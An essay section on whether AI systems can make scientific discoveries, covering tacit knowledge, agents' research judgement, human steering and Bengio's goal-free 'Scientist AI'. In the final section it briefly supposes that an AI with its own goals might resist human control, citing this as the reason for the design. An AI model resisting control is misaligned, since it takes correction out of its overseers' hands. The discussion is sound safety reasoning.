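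### What scientists don't write down

When people describe an experiment to a machine, they can't include everything they know about doing it. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who got the laser to work had been in touch with someone who already had one.

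Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, extend this from building things to judging ideas. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One thought it looked professional, but all decided not to pursue it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that a small circle of people were citing each other, and that the paper strongly resembled other attacks on the theory of relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in small groups of experts. Language models learn from text, which appears after these conversations, so they are least reliable about the newest science.

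Some of these reasons don't seem to need much conversation. A search tool can check whether anyone cites a journal. Collins and Thorne note that it is harder to say how much mutual citation is too much. They also make an exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where people agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there. Mathematics may be similar, since mathematicians nearly always agree on what counts as a proof.

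Collins and Thorne's account of how models improve is less convincing. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a famous probability puzzle, and about a year later models were solving it. They attribute this to people writing about the altered puzzle in the meantime, or correcting the models by hand, rather than to better reasoning. This explanation is hard to test, because one can attribute any success to a text somewhere. It also fits the unit distance problem poorly, since nobody had written down the answer.

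Some of the talk between scientists now goes through models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. So agents seem to have picked up a good deal of local know-how about software, where nearly everything leaves a written record, much more than in physical lab work such as pipetting.

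### Does reading about life replace living it?

Tacit knowledge also includes much that people learn outside the laboratory. Luria's slot machine analogy is a good test of whether a model that has only read about everyday life is missing anything. The analogy needed only the fact that jackpots are rare, which any decent description of slot machines mentions and a model would have read thousands of times.

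If Luria's memoir is right, he saw a colleague hit a jackpot at a dance while he was thinking about bacteria, and this solved the problem of retrieval by bringing the analogy to mind. Reading couldn't have given him that experience at that moment. But going to dances is an inefficient way to find analogies. Any other reminder would have worked just as well, and a program can produce random reminders all day, as in Gwern's daydreaming loop.

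A model in 1943 that learned only by reading would have had more trouble learning about Luria's laboratory counts than about something as everyday as slot machines. The counts looked like failed measurements, which scientists rarely publish. Unless Luria had told the model about them, it would not have known about the problem that slot machines could help to solve.

Other discoveries may depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how a jar lid feels just before it gives, which could help an inventor working on a fastener. But for many purposes a description is enough. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as a baby, yet he lectured on optics at Cambridge in the early 18th century, because he could use geometry to work out how light bends. He still had a lifetime of touching and moving things to draw on, which a language model lacks. Nobody seems to have tested how much such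 experience matters for discovery.

### Judging which result matters

Agents that propose many experiments also have to decide which are worth pursuing. Kanke had the agents rank their five proposals before anyone ran them. An agent's top-ranked proposal was the one the judges valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the proposal the agent had written down first would have worked about as well. Ranking did better by 3 percentage points, and with so few papers the true difference could easily be zero or slightly negative.

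The agents also estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Kanke scored these forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the pass rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and a short description of the experiments did about as well, so designing the experiments apparently didn't help the agents predict the results.

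In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the ones the experts considered fatal. But the reviewers listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal, usually responding with a caveat. It's also unclear how good the reviewers' judgement was. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft it saw, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything regardless of quality would have looked just as accurate.

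AI companies still leave most of this judgement to people. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked, but high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People set priorities, decided which ideas and results to pursue, and stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it used an AI system to classify the tasks. Kanke cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which similarly found no evidence that four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research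 agendas or make budget decisions.

However, judging results is different from general agency. A journal editor can be an excellent judge of papers without being able to carry out any of the research. Models may lack a sense of what researchers in a field care about. They could perhaps learn this from many examples of good and bad decisions, but published papers contain few of the bad ones.

### Broad knowledge with people steering

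If people can choose the problem, do the laboratory work and judge the results, perhaps a model needs only broad knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this view, comparing models to writing, markets and bureaucracies. The price of wheat summarises what thousands of farmers and bakers know, but it isn't an agent. A language model similarly summarises what people have written. People still have to observe the world, revise their beliefs and come up with new goals. But by bringing so many perspectives together, a model could show people connections between fields that none of them could see alone.

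The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, also expect AI to help scientists more than it replaces them. They treat science as a search in four stages and write its productivity as

*ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*,

where *α* is productivity in generating questions, *β* in generating ideas, *γ* in designing experiments and *δ* in testing. If AI makes design and testing ten times as productive, science becomes a hundred times as productive, even if people choose questions exactly as they did before. Handing the questions to a machine that was only a tenth as good at them would cancel a tenfold gain elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues simply assume that good judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and they don't rule out that it will eventually acquire it.

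This view fits much of what happened in 2026, when people supplied lists of open problems and models solved some of them. But steering may be most of the work of discovery. If a person chooses the question, notices when the agent has gone wrong and picks out the one good result, we can't conclude that broad knowledge was enough. The person also becomes a bottleneck, which tends to be easy to miss when we multiply the four stages together. If each stage of a project takes a month and AI reduces the last three to nothing, the project still takes a month, so it is only four times as fast.

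Some models have also done more than map existing knowledge. They have searched for a counterexample that nearly everyone expected not to exist, which no library catalogue has done. This counts against the claim by Farrell and colleagues in March 2025 that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library catalogues are.

### Knowledge and agency together

David Deutsch, who emphasised choosing one's own motivations, would say that a discoverer must be an agent. Battleday and Gershman offer a more practical reason. Scientists usually revise a problem as they work on it, and often discover halfway through that it was the wrong one, as Lavoisier did when he found that air wasn't a single substance. Anyone directing a machine's research has to follow it closely enough to notice when the question needs to change, which means doing a large part of the research themselves.

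Three of Thomas Bloom's four conditions for finding the unit distance counterexample support this, because they concern what a mathematician would choose to try and how long she would keep at it. The failures Kirgis and colleagues describe also support it, because the agents knew the literature and had good ideas but didn't change course when they should have.

None of this shows that the agency has to be general. A mathematician who can't organise a holiday may still be able to spend five years on a theorem, give up hopeless approaches and recognise promising ones. An AI system could be a capable agent within mathematics and unable to run a café. The claim that discovery needs general agency is more plausible for a system that has to work in every science, including those that involve fieldwork or persuading people to take part in a study. But such a system could consist of many specialised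 agents, as Karnofsky and Drexler suggested.

### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks AI could help with science without being an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data and estimate how likely each is. The other would use these theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The researchers prefer this design because an intelligent system with its own goals might resist attempts to control it.

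Such a system could recommend experiments without having goals or caring how they turn out, because it can calculate how much each one is likely to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose it gives equal probability to two explanations of why some bacteria resist a virus, contact with the virus and earlier mutation. Its uncertainty is one bit, the amount a single yes-or-no answer would settle. Taking ten samples from one culture would leave it at about one bit, because both explanations predict similar counts. The system could therefore recommend Luria's experiment of growing separate cultures, which would bring the uncertainty close to zero because the explanations predict very different amounts of variation between cultures.

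This is the most direct challenge to the idea that discovery needs agency, since it treats even the choice of experiment as a calculation. But a system that only answers questions may never be asked the right one. Luria at first wanted to know the proportion of resistant bacteria, and an accurate answer might have ended his inquiry. Gwern made a different objection in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that systems that choose their own actions will learn faster and be worth more money, so people will have strong reasons to build them.

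A Scientist AI could also easily become part of an agent. If a program sends each experiment it recommends to a robot and returns the result, the combined system plans, acts and adjusts its plans, even though the Scientist AI only answers questions. Having a person approve every step would be safer but slower. Even without that approval, a system that can only run experiments on bacteria falls far short of general agency.
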